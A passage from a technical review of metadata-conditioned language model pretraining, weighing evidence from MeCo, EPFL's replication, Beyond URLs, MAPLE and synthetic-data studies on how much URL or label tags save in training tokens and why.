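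The cooldown also doesn't delete what the model learned about a source. Cooldown documents carry no tags, so the model's response to a tag can change only as a side effect of training on untagged text. After the cooldown, Gao and colleagues could still make their model's output less toxic by putting en.wikipedia.org before the prompt, and could still raise or lower its benchmark scores with other URLs. In the example, someone who typed the forum's address could probably still get the forum's style, even though the model's default had become much cleaner.

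The effect of tags might weaken during a longer cooldown, since neural networks tend to lose abilities that they are no longer trained on. The comparison of cooldown lengths covers only untagged benchmark scores, so it doesn't show how quickly this happens. Mixing avoids the risk because the model trains on tagged documents until the last step. Fan and colleagues found that supplying a suitable URL raised their mixed model's average from 47.8% to 48.3%, about the same half-point gain that Gao and colleagues measured after a 10% cooldown. A 10% cooldown therefore doesn't seem to have weakened the model's response to tags much.

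## How much training data the method saves

Gao and colleagues report that MeCo saves a third of the training data, based on a single comparison between two models of 1.6 billion parameters. At three other model sizes and on two other corpora, they measured MeCo's gain in benchmark scores but not the tokens it saves. The group at EPFL found no gain from MeCo's schedule, but reported a 40% saving from mixing tagged and untagged text throughout training.

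### The main experiment

The main experiment has four models, all with Meta's Llama architecture and trained on text from DCLM. Gao and colleagues tested them on a sample of up to 1,000 questions per benchmark, with five worked examples and no tag in the prompt. They trained each model once.

| Training | Tokens | Average of ten benchmarks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 160 billion | 55.7 | 13.2 |
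| Ordinary, on text picked by a classifier | 160 billion | 56.0 | 13.3 |
| Ordinary, with more text | 240 billion | 56.7 | 12.9 |
| MeCo | 160 billion | 56.7 | 13.3 |

Data selection is the usual way to get more out of each token. Here a small classifier ranked the documents in a pool of 250 billion tokens, and the model trained on the top 70%. The gain was only 0.3 points, probably because DCLM's makers had already used the same classifier to select the corpus from RefinedWeb, a larger and less filtered collection of web pages. Gao and colleagues claim that MeCo still helps on a corpus where further selection does little, not that it generally beats selection.

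Selection also saves computation rather than text. A developer who owned the whole pool could have reached about 56.7% by training an ordinary model on nearly all of it, using 50% more computation.

MeCo did not improve perplexity, so the claimed saving applies only to benchmark scores, and its size depends on which benchmarks are averaged.

### From one point to a third less text

The method saves $1 - 160/240$, or 33%, of the training tokens. A one-point gain corresponds to that much text because the ordinary model improves slowly by this stage. Its average rose 1.7 points, from 54.0% to 55.7%, when the training text doubled from 80 to 160 billion tokens.

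A small model of the learning curve shows how sensitive the saving is to the scores. Suppose that every 50% increase in text adds one point, as the increase from 160 to 240 billion tokens did. If MeCo beats ordinary training by $\Delta$ points at 160 billion tokens, the ordinary model needs

$$N = 160 \times 1.5^{\Delta} \text{ billion tokens}$$

to catch up, and the saving is $1 - 1.5^{-\Delta}$. A gain of 1.0 gives 33% by construction, a gain of 0.7 gives 25%, and a gain of 1.3 gives 41%. An error of 0.3 points in the measured gain therefore moves the saving by about eight percentage points. The assumed curve rests on two finished runs, though it also predicts the 1.7 points that the ordinary model gained between 80 and 160 billion tokens.

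The training curves also give an estimate of the saving. MeCo reached 55.4% after 112 billion tokens and 56.1% after 128 billion, counting a cooldown for each checkpoint. By interpolation, it passed the ordinary model's final score of 55.7% at about 119 billion tokens, a saving of 26%. This estimate is probably low, because the learning rate at that point in the schedule is about two and a half times its final value, and models usually improve as it falls.

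MeCo's lead over ordinary training was 0.3 points at 32 billion tokens, 1.0 at 96 billion and 1.5 at 144 billion. It fell to 1.0 at 160 billion because the ordinary model gained 0.7 points in the last 16 billion tokens. More than half of that gain came from one benchmark, CommonsenseQA, where the ordinary model rose from 60.6% to 64.8%. The curves don't show the lead fading with more training, but they end at 160 billion tokens, and large developers train on trillions.

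### Gains and losses by benchmark

The average gains are equal, but they are spread differently across the benchmarks. The table compares what the ordinary model gained from 80 billion more tokens with what it would have gained from tags. Three of the benchmarks are new here. In WinoGrande, the model picks which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. In HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. In Social IQA, it answers questions about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations.

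| Benchmark | Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | Change with 80 billion more tokens | Change with MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | +3.8 | +5.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.2 | +2.6 | +3.3 |
| WinoGrande | 62.0 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 42.7 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| HellaSwag | 66.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| MMLU | 36.1 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| PIQA | 74.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
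| Social IQA | 54.2 | +0.7 | −1.6 |

MeCo's score changes on the ten benchmarks add up to 10.0 points, of which 8.5 come from OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA. On the other eight, its average gain is 0.2 points, compared with 0.5 for the longer ordinary run. By the curve above, rescaled to those eight, the saving would be about 15% instead of 33%. Dropping a method's two best benchmarks after seeing the results biases the comparison against it, so 15% isn't a better estimate, but it does show that the 33% figure depends heavily on those two benchmarks.

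TruthfulQA is weak evidence that models learn faster with MeCo, since the ordinary model's score on it fell during training while its other scores rose. OpenBookQA is better evidence, because MeCo improved scores on it in every setting that Gao and colleagues tried. But the test is small. Its scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which implies 500 questions, so the 5.2-point gain is 26 more correct answers.

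On MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the set, training on 80 billion more tokens added a full point, while tags added 0.2. Scores for the other three model sizes trained on DCLM changed by between −0.1 and +0.3 points with tags. In the Princeton experiments, tags did not substitute for more text in improving exam knowledge.

The declines on PIQA, CommonsenseQA and Social IQA are harder to interpret because none of them holds in every setting. CommonsenseQA fell by 1.0 in the main run but rose by 5.0 with the 3-billion-parameter model and by 2.8 with the 8-billion-parameter model. Social IQA fell at all three of the larger sizes on DCLM but rose by 2.4 on RefinedWeb. PIQA changed little in most settings.

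### Other sizes and corpora

Gao and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a MeCo model in six settings, counting the main one.

| Parameters | Corpus | Tokens | Ordinary | MeCo | Gain | Benchmarks improved, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | +0.2 | 5 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | +1.0 | 7 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | +0.6 | 5 |
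| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | +0.6 | 4 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 | +1.1 | 7 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 | +0.8 | 9 |

MeCo won all six comparisons. If tags did nothing and each comparison were a coin toss, the probability of six wins would be 1 in 64. Without the two influential benchmarks, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, all six gains remain positive but shrink to between 0.1 and 0.7 points. This consistency is better evidence that tags help than the size of any single gain.

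It is much less clear that metadata helps larger models more. Gao and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters or more gained more than the 600-million-parameter model, but they called the trend noisy. The 8-billion-parameter run isn't directly comparable with the others, because its training was unstable and it used half the text and a sixth of the learning rate. That model also beat its ordinary counterpart on only four of ten benchmarks. Its average was higher because gains of 3.8 points on both ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA and 2.8 on CommonsenseQA outweighed six smaller losses.

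Judged by the ordinary model's average scores, DCLM is the highest-quality corpus, followed by RefinedWeb and then C4. C4 shows the largest gain, but most of it comes from a 7.5-point rise on TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, the gain on C4 is 0.4 points, the smallest of the three, so these results are weak evidence that source labels matter most for the lowest-quality text.

The 33% figure applies only to the 1.6-billion-parameter model on DCLM, the only setting with an ordinary run on more text. The 0.6-point gain at 3 billion parameters could mean a larger or smaller saving, depending on how quickly an ordinary model of that size is still improving with more text. Gao and colleagues write "up to a 33% speedup" in their conclusion, which is more careful than the wording in their abstract.

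### How noisy the scores are

Each of these models was trained only once, so part of any gain could be luck. Otherwise identical training runs give different scores if they start from different random parameters or see the documents in a different order. The noise estimate of 0.1 points comes from the three endings that Gao and colleagues gave the main ordinary model, which averaged 55.7%, 55.5% and 55.6%.

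By that measure, a one-point gain looks very large. The comparison also slightly favors ordinary training, because the main results use the best of its three runs as the baseline. On CommonsenseQA, the three runs averaged 63.8%, the same as MeCo, so MeCo's apparent loss there is probably noise. MeCo still scores below the three-run averages on PIQA and Social IQA.

The spread among the three runs understates the noise, however, because they share the first 90% of their training. On OpenBookQA, the three finished models scored between 45.8% and 46.2%, but the same ordinary model had scored 50.2% after 48 billion tokens and 44.2% after 128 billion. Since the score varied by six points while the model was otherwise improving, it would probably also differ between two models trained separately from the start.

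The limited number of benchmark questions adds uncertainty that retraining cannot remove. A model that answers about half of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of 1.6 points on that benchmark, and the standard error of the ten-benchmark average is about 0.5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces the error, because only questions that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If the models differ on 10% to 20% of questions, the standard error of the gain is between 0.3 and 0.5 points. The main gain is then two to three standard errors from zero. There is very unlikely to be no gain at all, but the gain could plausibly be half a point, which would be a saving of 18% by the curve above.

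In *KoCo*, Li, Cai and Shen (2026) tested the released 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on every question in each benchmark instead of a sample. Gao and colleagues also used seven of these benchmarks, and the two sets of scores agree to within 0.4 points on six of them. On the seventh, TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues measured 36.3% and Gao and colleagues 38.5%. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so sampling can't explain the difference, and the two evaluations probably differ in some other detail. Li and colleagues did not score the matching ordinary model, so their results are a check on MeCo's scores but not on its gain over that model.

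### The test at EPFL

Fan and colleagues ran the main independent test, using about 800 GPU hours per model. Mixing tagged and untagged documents raised accuracy from 46.7% to 47.8% with five worked examples. The gain was spread more evenly than MeCo's. The tagged model did better on all nine benchmarks, including MMLU, where it gained a full point.

The average score of Fan and colleagues' tagged model had already matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 of the 100 billion tokens, which they call a 40% acceleration. The 33% that Gao and colleagues at Princeton reported for MeCo isn't directly comparable, because it is based on how much extra text an ordinary model needs to catch up with a finished MeCo model. By Fan and colleagues' method, MeCo saves the 26% estimated above from its training curves.

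The gain held up in *Beyond URLs*, where three runs averaged 47.7%. The paper repeated only the settings that beat ordinary training, so the baseline of 46.7% is still the same single run. The control model with empty tags also scored 46.7% and is close to a second baseline. Two untagged models are too few to measure the noise well, but their agreement makes it less likely that the gain came from an unlucky baseline.

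Fan and colleagues attribute their failure to reproduce MeCo's gain to a different corpus, a different model or a different evaluation package, LM-Eval-Harness instead of OLMES. None of these is enough on its own, because mixed-in URL tags produced a clear gain under the same conditions. An explanation would also have to show why these differences would suit mixing but not a cooldown. The cooldown is also unlikely to have been too short, because a tenth of the EPFL run is about 4,800 updates, more than Princeton's 4,000. EPFL's lower learning rate remains a possible cause.

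Another possibility is a mismatch between training and testing. Fan and colleagues describe the cooldown text as standard data and put an empty tag before the test questions. If both apply to the MeCo run, the test included special tokens that were missing from the last tenth of the model's training.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmarks. The EPFL set contains eight of Princeton's ten, plus LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. It omits OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which supplied most of MeCo's gain at Princeton. The table compares each laboratory's gains over its own ordinary models, first on its full set and then on the eight shared benchmarks.

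| Laboratory and method | Gain on its own full set | Gain on the eight shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton, tags then cooldown | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Princeton, tagged and plain text mixed | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| EPFL, tags then cooldown | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| EPFL, tagged and plain text mixed | +1.1 | +1.3 |

On the shared benchmarks, the two laboratories' MeCo results differ by 0.3 points, which is within the uncertainty from the questions alone. EPFL's failure to reproduce the gain therefore conflicts with Princeton's result much less than the headline averages suggest. EPFL's success with mixing stands out, because Princeton's version of the same arrangement did not match it.

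The content of the tags may explain some of that difference. Princeton's tags contained only the domain, while EPFL's contained the full URL. In *Beyond URLs*, a domain-only tag averaged 47.2%, about half the gain of the full URL. This explanation is also incomplete, because full URLs and domains performed almost identically in Princeton's experiments.

No published work has settled the question. The EPFL follow-up kept the mixed arrangement and did not rerun MeCo's schedule. It credits both earlier papers with saving 30% to 40% of tokens, although the second had failed to reproduce the first. A good first step would be to score EPFL's existing models with OLMES, which needs no new training and would add the missing OpenBookQA results.

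### Evidence from 2026

The three main papers have all been peer reviewed. MeCo was published in July 2025, Fan and colleagues presented their study at NeurIPS 2025, and *Beyond URLs* appeared at ICLR 2026. Reviewers assess a paper's methods and reasoning but don't normally repeat pretraining runs. As of October 2026, EPFL's appears to be the only published rerun of MeCo's schedule, and there appears to be no published comparison of tagged and untagged pretraining for models above 8 billion parameters.

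In the closest thing to a replication, Li and colleagues, based mainly at Shenzhen University, replaced the URL with three short labels that a 4-billion-parameter language model assigned to each document. They trained models of 300 million and 600 million parameters from scratch and report that those trained with labels converged about 30% faster than those trained without. The saving is of the same order as the one found at Princeton and EPFL, but the models were even smaller, and a developer would have to weigh the saving against the computation needed to label the whole corpus.

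In their other experiment, Li and colleagues trained the released MeCo model on another 8 billion tokens of plain DCLM text, and its average on their own set of ten benchmarks fell from 52.4% to 51.6%. Its CommonsenseQA score fell furthest, from 64.0% to 59.5%. Gao and colleagues had seen a similar drop on that benchmark when they lengthened the cooldown to 30% of training. MeCo's gain may therefore be sensitive to how much plain text follows the tagged stage. However, restarting a finished model can lower its scores for reasons unrelated to tags, and Li and colleagues did not continue training an ordinary model for comparison.

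*MAPLE*, the study of tagged news articles, tested whether models answer questions correctly when the right answer depends on the country. It found that tags in pretraining gave a "modest but consistent benefit" beyond what a tag in the prompt achieved alone. This supports the general idea that source information helps, but the study did not measure how many training tokens the tags save.

*Step 3.5 Flash* reports that StepFun chose an attention design for its model by training four versions of a 30-billion-parameter network, with about 3 billion parameters active per token, on roughly 1.4 trillion tokens each. That is almost nine times the length of MeCo's main run. StepFun could have also trained a tagged and an untagged version at that scale. This would have provided the missing evidence on whether the saving measured at 160 billion tokens holds at the lengths developers actually use.

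## Which kinds of metadata help

Most of the savings reported so far come from tags that contain a web address. An address identifies a page's publisher, often suggests its subject, and groups the page with others from the same site. To find out which of these matters, Gao and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter model again with six other kinds of tag, using the same 160 billion tokens of DCLM text and the same untagged cooldown.

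### Substitutes for the domain

For each tag, the table gives an average over all ten benchmarks and an average that excludes OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, which accounted for most of MeCo's gain in the main experiment.

| Tag | Example | Ten benchmarks | Without OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Domain (MeCo) | en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Full URL | en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates | 56.8 | 60.1 |
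| Ending of the domain | org | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Domain, for the most common 0.2% of sites | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Domain, for the most common 2% of sites | en.wikipedia.org or "unknown" | 56.3 | 59.8 |
| Random string for each domain | 7dsjuj3a-olp0 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Topic written by a model | Technology leader biography | 56.6 | 59.9 |

All seven tags beat ordinary training on the full set, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The seven comparisons share one ordinary model, so if that model scored low by chance, all seven gains are overstated. The tags differ from one another by at most 0.6 points, little more than the error from the limited number of benchmark questions, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

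Gao and colleagues conclude that the domain is about the right level of detail, because the full URL adds almost nothing and the ending alone does worse. The result for the ending is more robust, since the ending trails the domain in both columns, by 0.5 and 0.4 points. It is also expected, because "org" or "com" gives very little information about a page. The full URL leads the domain by 0.4 points in the right-hand column, but only because of CommonsenseQA, where it scored 68.3% and the domain 63.8%.

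To test whether MeCo depends on a few big publishers, Gao and colleagues trained two models with tags only for common sites. In DCLM, the top 0.2% of sites, each with more than about 1,000 documents, supply 41.6% of the corpus, and the top 2%, each with more than about 100, supply 65.1%. One model had tags for the top 0.2% and the other for the top 2%, and documents from all other sites got the tag "unknown". Both scored slightly below MeCo, and Gao and colleagues infer that tags on rare sites help too. The evidence for this is thin, because if rare-site tags helped, tagging the top 2% should have worked better than tagging the top 0.2%, and it did not. In the right-hand column, the most restricted tag has the highest score in the table.

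In the most informative test, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with its own random string, placed before every page from that site. A model can learn what a real domain implies from the documents that follow it and from the name itself, since a site with "recipes" in its address probably resembles other sites with that word. Random strings leave only the documents to learn from. The score was 56.7% with both real domains and random strings, so showing the model which pages belong together was enough to reach it. The results may be too noisy to reveal a small benefit from readable names. Readable names are still necessary for steering a model with an invented address, because no user could guess the right random string.

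Tagging documents with model-written topics, which group them by content instead of source, scored 56.6%, about as well as tagging them with the domain. This suggests that tags can help without grouping documents by publisher. The labelling took as much computation as the training, so the result is more useful for understanding how tags work than for deciding what a developer should do.

### Coarse and fine labels

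Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that tagging pages by quality score or by broad topic and format did not help, so not every sensible grouping does. FineWeb-Edu includes a score from 0 to 5 for each page's educational value, assigned by a small model trained on ratings from Llama 3. The corpus keeps only pages whose score rounds to 3 or more, so the quality tag, which is the rounded score, has three possible values. The other tag combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, for 576 classes. With five worked examples in the prompt, training with the quality tag gave an average of 46.6% over the nine benchmarks, and training with the topic and format tag gave 46.7%, the same as ordinary training.

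Combining these labels with the URL was worse than using the URL alone. The average score was 47.8% with the URL alone, 46.7% with the topic and format added, 46.1% with the quality score added, and 46.0% with both added. These were single runs, but all three combinations lost 1.1 to 1.8 points, which is more than most of the differences in this literature. Fan and colleagues suggest that the labels gave the model conflicting signals, because the groups it infers from URLs may not match the assigned classes. Since a model could learn to ignore the extra information, the damage must come from how it trains on a richer tag or from testing it without a tag.

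*Beyond URLs* tested finer versions of the same labels. For quality, the EPFL group used the unrounded score, multiplied by ten and truncated to a whole number between 25 and 50. For topic and format, they had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write two short phrases, such as "quantum physics, research paper", without a fixed list. They also tried placing each label after the document instead of before it.

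| Label | Possible values | Placed before the text | Placed after the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Empty tag | 1 | 46.7 | not tested |
| Five learnable tokens | 1 | 47.1 | not tested |
| Quality, rounded | 3 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality, fine | 26 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed list | 576 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, open-ended | unlimited | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Full URL | unlimited | 47.7 | 46.8 |

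Scores above 46.7 are averages over three training runs, and the others come from single runs. Training with the fine quality score or the URL matched ordinary training's final result after 60 billion of the 100 billion tokens, and training with open-ended topics matched it after 80 billion.

The EPFL group concludes that fine granularity makes a label useful. This fits the results within each pair of labels placed before the text, but not across pairs, because 576 classes divide the corpus far more finely than 26 quality levels and yet gained nothing. It also doesn't fit Princeton's result for the ending of the domain, a very coarse label that still gained half a point. Finer labels may help, but the number of possible values doesn't predict which labels will.

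Combining fine labels did not produce larger gains. A model with both the URL and the fine quality score in its tag improved faster than the others early in training but finished about level with a model trained without metadata. Putting the URL before the text and the rounded quality score after it was no better than the URL alone.

*Step 3.5 Flash* describes tags that combine several coarse fields, a kind of combination that did badly in EPFL's experiments on FineWeb-Edu. But FineWeb-Edu contains only English web pages that had already passed a quality filter. StepFun's corpus is far more varied, so a coarse label there separates documents that differ much more. StepFun published no comparison of labels that would test whether this makes coarse tags more useful.

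### Five tokens with no meaning

In one row of the table, the average rose to 47.1% with tokens that carried no information about any particular document, which makes the other rows harder to interpret. The EPFL group added five new tokens to the vocabulary and put them, in the same order, before 90% of the training sequences. They left these tokens out of the loss, as they did with other tags before the text.

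Each position in the network uses only earlier positions, so information can't flow from the text into these tokens. However, the words of a document can attend to these tokens more or less strongly. The EPFL group measured this on synthetic documents of high, medium and low quality. In the last layer, the high-quality documents attended much less to the fourth token than the others did. Attention patterns also differed more between quality levels than within them. The group found no such separation among documents sorted by topic or format.

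The group concludes that a model can learn to encode quality through tokens that have no meaning of their own. The measurement shows that the model treats good and bad text differently, but not that this difference caused the gain.

The five tokens are a useful control for the other labels. If they help, a fair baseline for a quality score is 47.1%, and the fine score and the open-ended topics beat it by only 0.2 points. If they don't help, 0.4 points can arise by chance in this setup, even after averaging over three runs, and their total gain of 0.6 isn't much larger. Either way, there isn't good evidence that the content of a quality score or a topic label improved the benchmarks. The evidence for the full URL is stronger, since it beats the five tokens by 0.6 points and ordinary training by 1.0.

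### The parts of a URL

Gao and colleagues use "URL suffix" to mean the ending of the domain, such as "org". *Beyond URLs* uses it to mean everything after the domain, which the rest of this section calls the path. The EPFL group splits an address such as https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata into "https://", the domain en.wikipedia.org, and the path /wiki/Metadata. They trained a separate model with each part alone as the tag.

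| Part of the URL in the tag | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Path only | 46.9 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |
| No tag | 46.7 |

The researchers also looked at where a model trained on full URLs directs its attention, using 100 documents from FineWeb-Edu. Much of the attention to the tag went to "https://", which is almost the same for every page and gives no information about its content. Such a token is called an attention sink. The attention weights at each position must sum to one, so a part of the network that has nothing useful to look up must still place its weight somewhere, and trained models tend to place it on the first few tokens because they are always there. Attention is therefore a poor guide to usefulness, and the tag with only "https://" did not help despite its prominent position.

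Conditioning on the domain alone gained 0.5 points, and on the path alone 0.2. The EPFL group reads this as evidence that the two supply different information, with the domain mostly indicating format and quality and the path indicating the topic. This is plausible, since the full URL did better than either. But the path's gain is too small to distinguish from no gain, and the domain's gain is about as large as the gain from five meaningless tokens.

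The path had a much clearer effect on the training loss, which fell nearly as fast with the path alone as with the full URL. The EPFL group attributes this to a copying effect. A path often works as a short summary of the page, so the model can take words from the tag and predict them in the text. (The main text of *Beyond URLs* credits the fast drop to the run with "https://" alone, but the appendix credits the path, and only the path contains anything to copy.)

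A short calculation shows why this effect is large for URLs and invisible for other labels. Let $C$ be the tag and $X$ the document. The training loss doesn't count the tag's own tokens, so the lowest average loss that a perfect model could reach is

$$H(X \mid C) = H(X) - I(X; C), \qquad I(X; C) \le H(C) \le \ln K$$

Here $H(X)$ is the lowest loss without a tag, $I(X;C)$ is how much the tag reduces it, and $K$ is the number of values the tag can take. The reduction can't exceed the amount of information in the tag. Per document, it is at most 1.1 for three quality levels, 3.3 for 26 levels, and 6.4 for 576 classes. A page of 1,000 tokens has a total loss of about 2,600, so even the 576 classes could reduce it by only about 0.25%.

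A path can lower the loss by more than that. Suppose it contains the page's title and a few names that would otherwise have added 25 units of loss. The average loss falls from 2.6 to 2.575 per token, and perplexity falls from 13.5 to 13.1. That is slightly more than Princeton's ordinary model gained from 80 billion extra tokens, which took it from 13.2 to 12.9. But this gain comes from copying text out of the path, which teaches the model nothing about the world and isn't possible on benchmark questions, because they come without a path.

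This also explains why, in the earlier EPFL experiments, only tags that included the URL lowered training perplexity from the start. Lower loss on tagged text is weak evidence that the model is learning anything from a label. The fine quality score and the open-ended topics raised benchmark scores somewhat without visibly lowering loss, while the path visibly lowered loss without raising the scores.

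### Labels after the document

A tag after the text can help only by giving the model something to predict. The EPFL group expected that predicting a page's URL, quality score or topic would push the model to build a summary of the page good enough to recover the tag.

The best results from tags after the text were weaker than those from tags before it. Open-ended topics reached 47.3% and rounded quality scores 47.1%, and both matched ordinary training's final score with about 20% fewer tokens. The URL was the best label before the text but gained only 0.1 points after it. A URL is hard to predict from a page, and learning to predict it mostly teaches the model how one website names its pages.

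For quality scores the order reversed. The fine score did better before the text, and the rounded score did better after it, by 47.1% to 46.8%. The EPFL group found that the model trained with fine scores predicted the two-digit score very accurately. They suggest that it specialized too much in this task at the expense of others. To test this, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's internal activations. Probes on the fine-score model identified quality as well as or better than probes on the rounded-score model, but were worse at identifying topic, which fits their explanation.

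However, there is little for this explanation to account for, because the entire difference between the two models comes from Social IQA, where the fine model scored 36.5% and the rounded one 40.6%. Both average 48.0% on the other eight benchmarks. The gain from open-ended topics is also concentrated, with more than half coming from LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word.

### Country and continent tags

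General benchmarks may miss what a model learns from a label. A country tag, for example, should matter mainly for questions whose answer depends on the country. *Metadata Conditioned Large Language Models for Localization* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026), renamed *MAPLE* in a revised version, tested such labels on English news from 17 countries. The first version covers 31 models with 500 million or 1 billion parameters, each trained on 41.9 billion tokens, and the revision adds a few more, including two with 3 billion parameters. The researchers trained some models with only one or two of the tag's three fields (URL, country and continent) to compare the fields.

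Conditioning on the URL alone provided almost all the benefit. In the first version it gave lower perplexity than all three fields together, and in the revision it nearly matched them. Country or continent tags without the URL did worse, and adding them to the URL changed little. Mukherjee and colleagues had expected the fuller tags to do better. They attribute the result to URLs already containing the country. Of the 15.6 million URLs in the training set, 42.7% contain a country code, mostly as the domain ending, such as ".uk" or ".in".

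Their perplexity figures suggest that geography is only a small part of what the URL contributes. In one matched pair of 1-billion-parameter models, perplexity was 9.33 with tags in training and testing and 9.97 with none. The tags therefore lowered the loss by 0.066 per token, or 16 to 23 per article of 243 to 341 tokens, the range of average lengths across the four continents. By the bound above, a label with 17 possible countries can reduce the loss by at most 2.8 per article, and the continent adds nothing once the country is known. The rest must come from other sources, such as the identity of the newspaper, headline words in the path, or better learning in general, but the perplexity figures don't show how much each contributes.

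When the same two models were tested on plain articles without tags, the tagged model had a perplexity of 10.45, worse than the ordinary model's 9.97. MeCo's cooldown is meant to fix this weakness.

The probes gave a stronger geographic result. Using activations from the model trained with URLs, a simple classifier identified an article's country 89.5% of the time and its continent 91.5% of the time, compared with 52.0% and 67.5% for the model trained without metadata. But the probe on the URL model used activations from the end of the tag, just after the model had processed the address, so some of its accuracy comes from the country code in the URL.

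The most direct test is a set of 18,700 multiple-choice questions about the 17 countries. Of these, 1,700 do not name the country, and the right answer depends on which country is meant. One asks which pair of programme names would appear in coverage of a province expanding full-day kindergarten. The answer is JK-SK in Canada and Pre-K-K in the United States. The table shows the gain, in points, of models with tags in both training and testing over models with tags in neither.

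| Parameters | All questions | Questions that name the country | Questions that leave it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | +1.4 | +0.9 | +6.7 |
| 3 billion | +2.8 | +2.1 | +9.2 |

All of these gains exceed the uncertainty from the choice of questions, though each model had only one training run. The right-hand column combines the effect of training with tags and the effect of having the country in the prompt, since only the tagged models had it there. Alibaba's 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which was pretrained without such tags, gained 8.8 points on the same questions when tags were added to the prompt. The column for questions that name the country is better evidence for training with tags. There, adding tags to the prompt lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.7 points, while the 3-billion-parameter model trained with tags gained 2.1.

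Mukherjee and colleagues also left one continent at a time out of the training data and found that tags could not make up for the missing text. Perplexity rose on articles from the missing continent whether or not the model had trained with metadata. A country tag can help a model use what it learned about Kenya, but it doesn't replace training on Kenyan newspapers.

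## Why metadata helps, and when it hurts

Random strings helped Princeton's models as much as real domains did, so most of the benefit can't come from the meaning of the address. A tag could still help the model identify which sources are worth learning from. It might also sort the corpus into groups, which would help the model organize what it learns from the text. Or it might give the model information about a document at the start that it would otherwise have to infer while reading.

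Gao and colleagues suggest that metadata may help by favouring useful sources and improving organization, but they call these hypotheses preliminary and acknowledge that they have no mechanistic understanding of the gain. The explanations are hard to separate in web text because nobody knows everything that a domain implies about a page. Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from artificial data, where researchers decide what the tag reveals.

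### Marked facts among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a marker helps a model store useful facts when most of its training text is junk. They invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. A program wrote each biography as six sentences, choosing from 50 phrasings for each attribute and shuffling the order, so a person's facts recurred in training but the exact wording almost never did. Nearly all the facts were random, so a model could complete them only if it had stored them. Each person's facts contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name.

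Models trained only on these biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven eighths of the training tokens with junk, which consisted of biographies from a pool of 100 million other people. With 200,000 useful people and 100 exposures each, each person in the junk pool would appear only about once, too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. In some runs, they put a special token before every useful biography. The table compares each run with a baseline of 100 exposures and no junk.

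| Training text | Exposures per useful fact | Loss of capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven eighths junk | 100 | 20-fold |
| Seven eighths junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| Seven eighths junk | 600 | 1.5-fold |
| Seven eighths junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 100 | 2-fold |
| Seven eighths junk, useful text marked | 300 | none |
| Seven eighths repetitive junk | 100 | none |

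For a model with 100 million parameters, these losses would mean roughly 100 million bits of useful facts without junk, 5 million with unmarked junk, and 50 million with the marker. Marked data also needed less text, matching the junk-free result after 300 exposures, while unmarked data still fell short after 1,000. These results probably understate the difference, because Allen-Zhu and Li searched more widely for good training settings in the runs they expected to go badly.

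The special token had no prior meaning, and nothing told the model that it stood for quality. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can find knowledge-rich sources by itself, and they expect domain names on real pages to have the same effect. But the useful and junk biographies were both fictional and came from the same templates, and the useful ones differed only in that their facts recurred. The model could therefore learn that marked facts were worth storing because they would recur, which is different from learning that a source is accurate. Junk biographies that recycled only 1,000 people did no harm, so the damage came from an endless supply of facts that each appeared too rarely for the model to learn.

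It is unclear how much of this carries over to web pages. Princeton and EPFL trained mainly on corpora that a filter had already cleaned, with much less junk than seven eighths. If the gain came mainly from favouring good sources, a quality score should help at least as much as a URL, because it measures quality directly. But the rounded score gave no gain at EPFL. The gain should also be largest on the dirtiest corpus, and in the Princeton results it is only if TruthfulQA is included. The mechanism looks real, but its effect was strong in an experiment built around junk, and there is little evidence that it causes the gains on web pages.

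### One model for many sources

Other theoretical work is relevant to the idea that tags help by grouping documents. *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares training one model on all $K$ labelled sources, using the label as an input, to training a separate model on each source. In the joint model, some parameters are specific to one source and the rest are shared by all of them.

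They measured error by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and averaged it over the sources. For the models they analysed, the guaranteed error of the joint model, divided by that of the separate models, is

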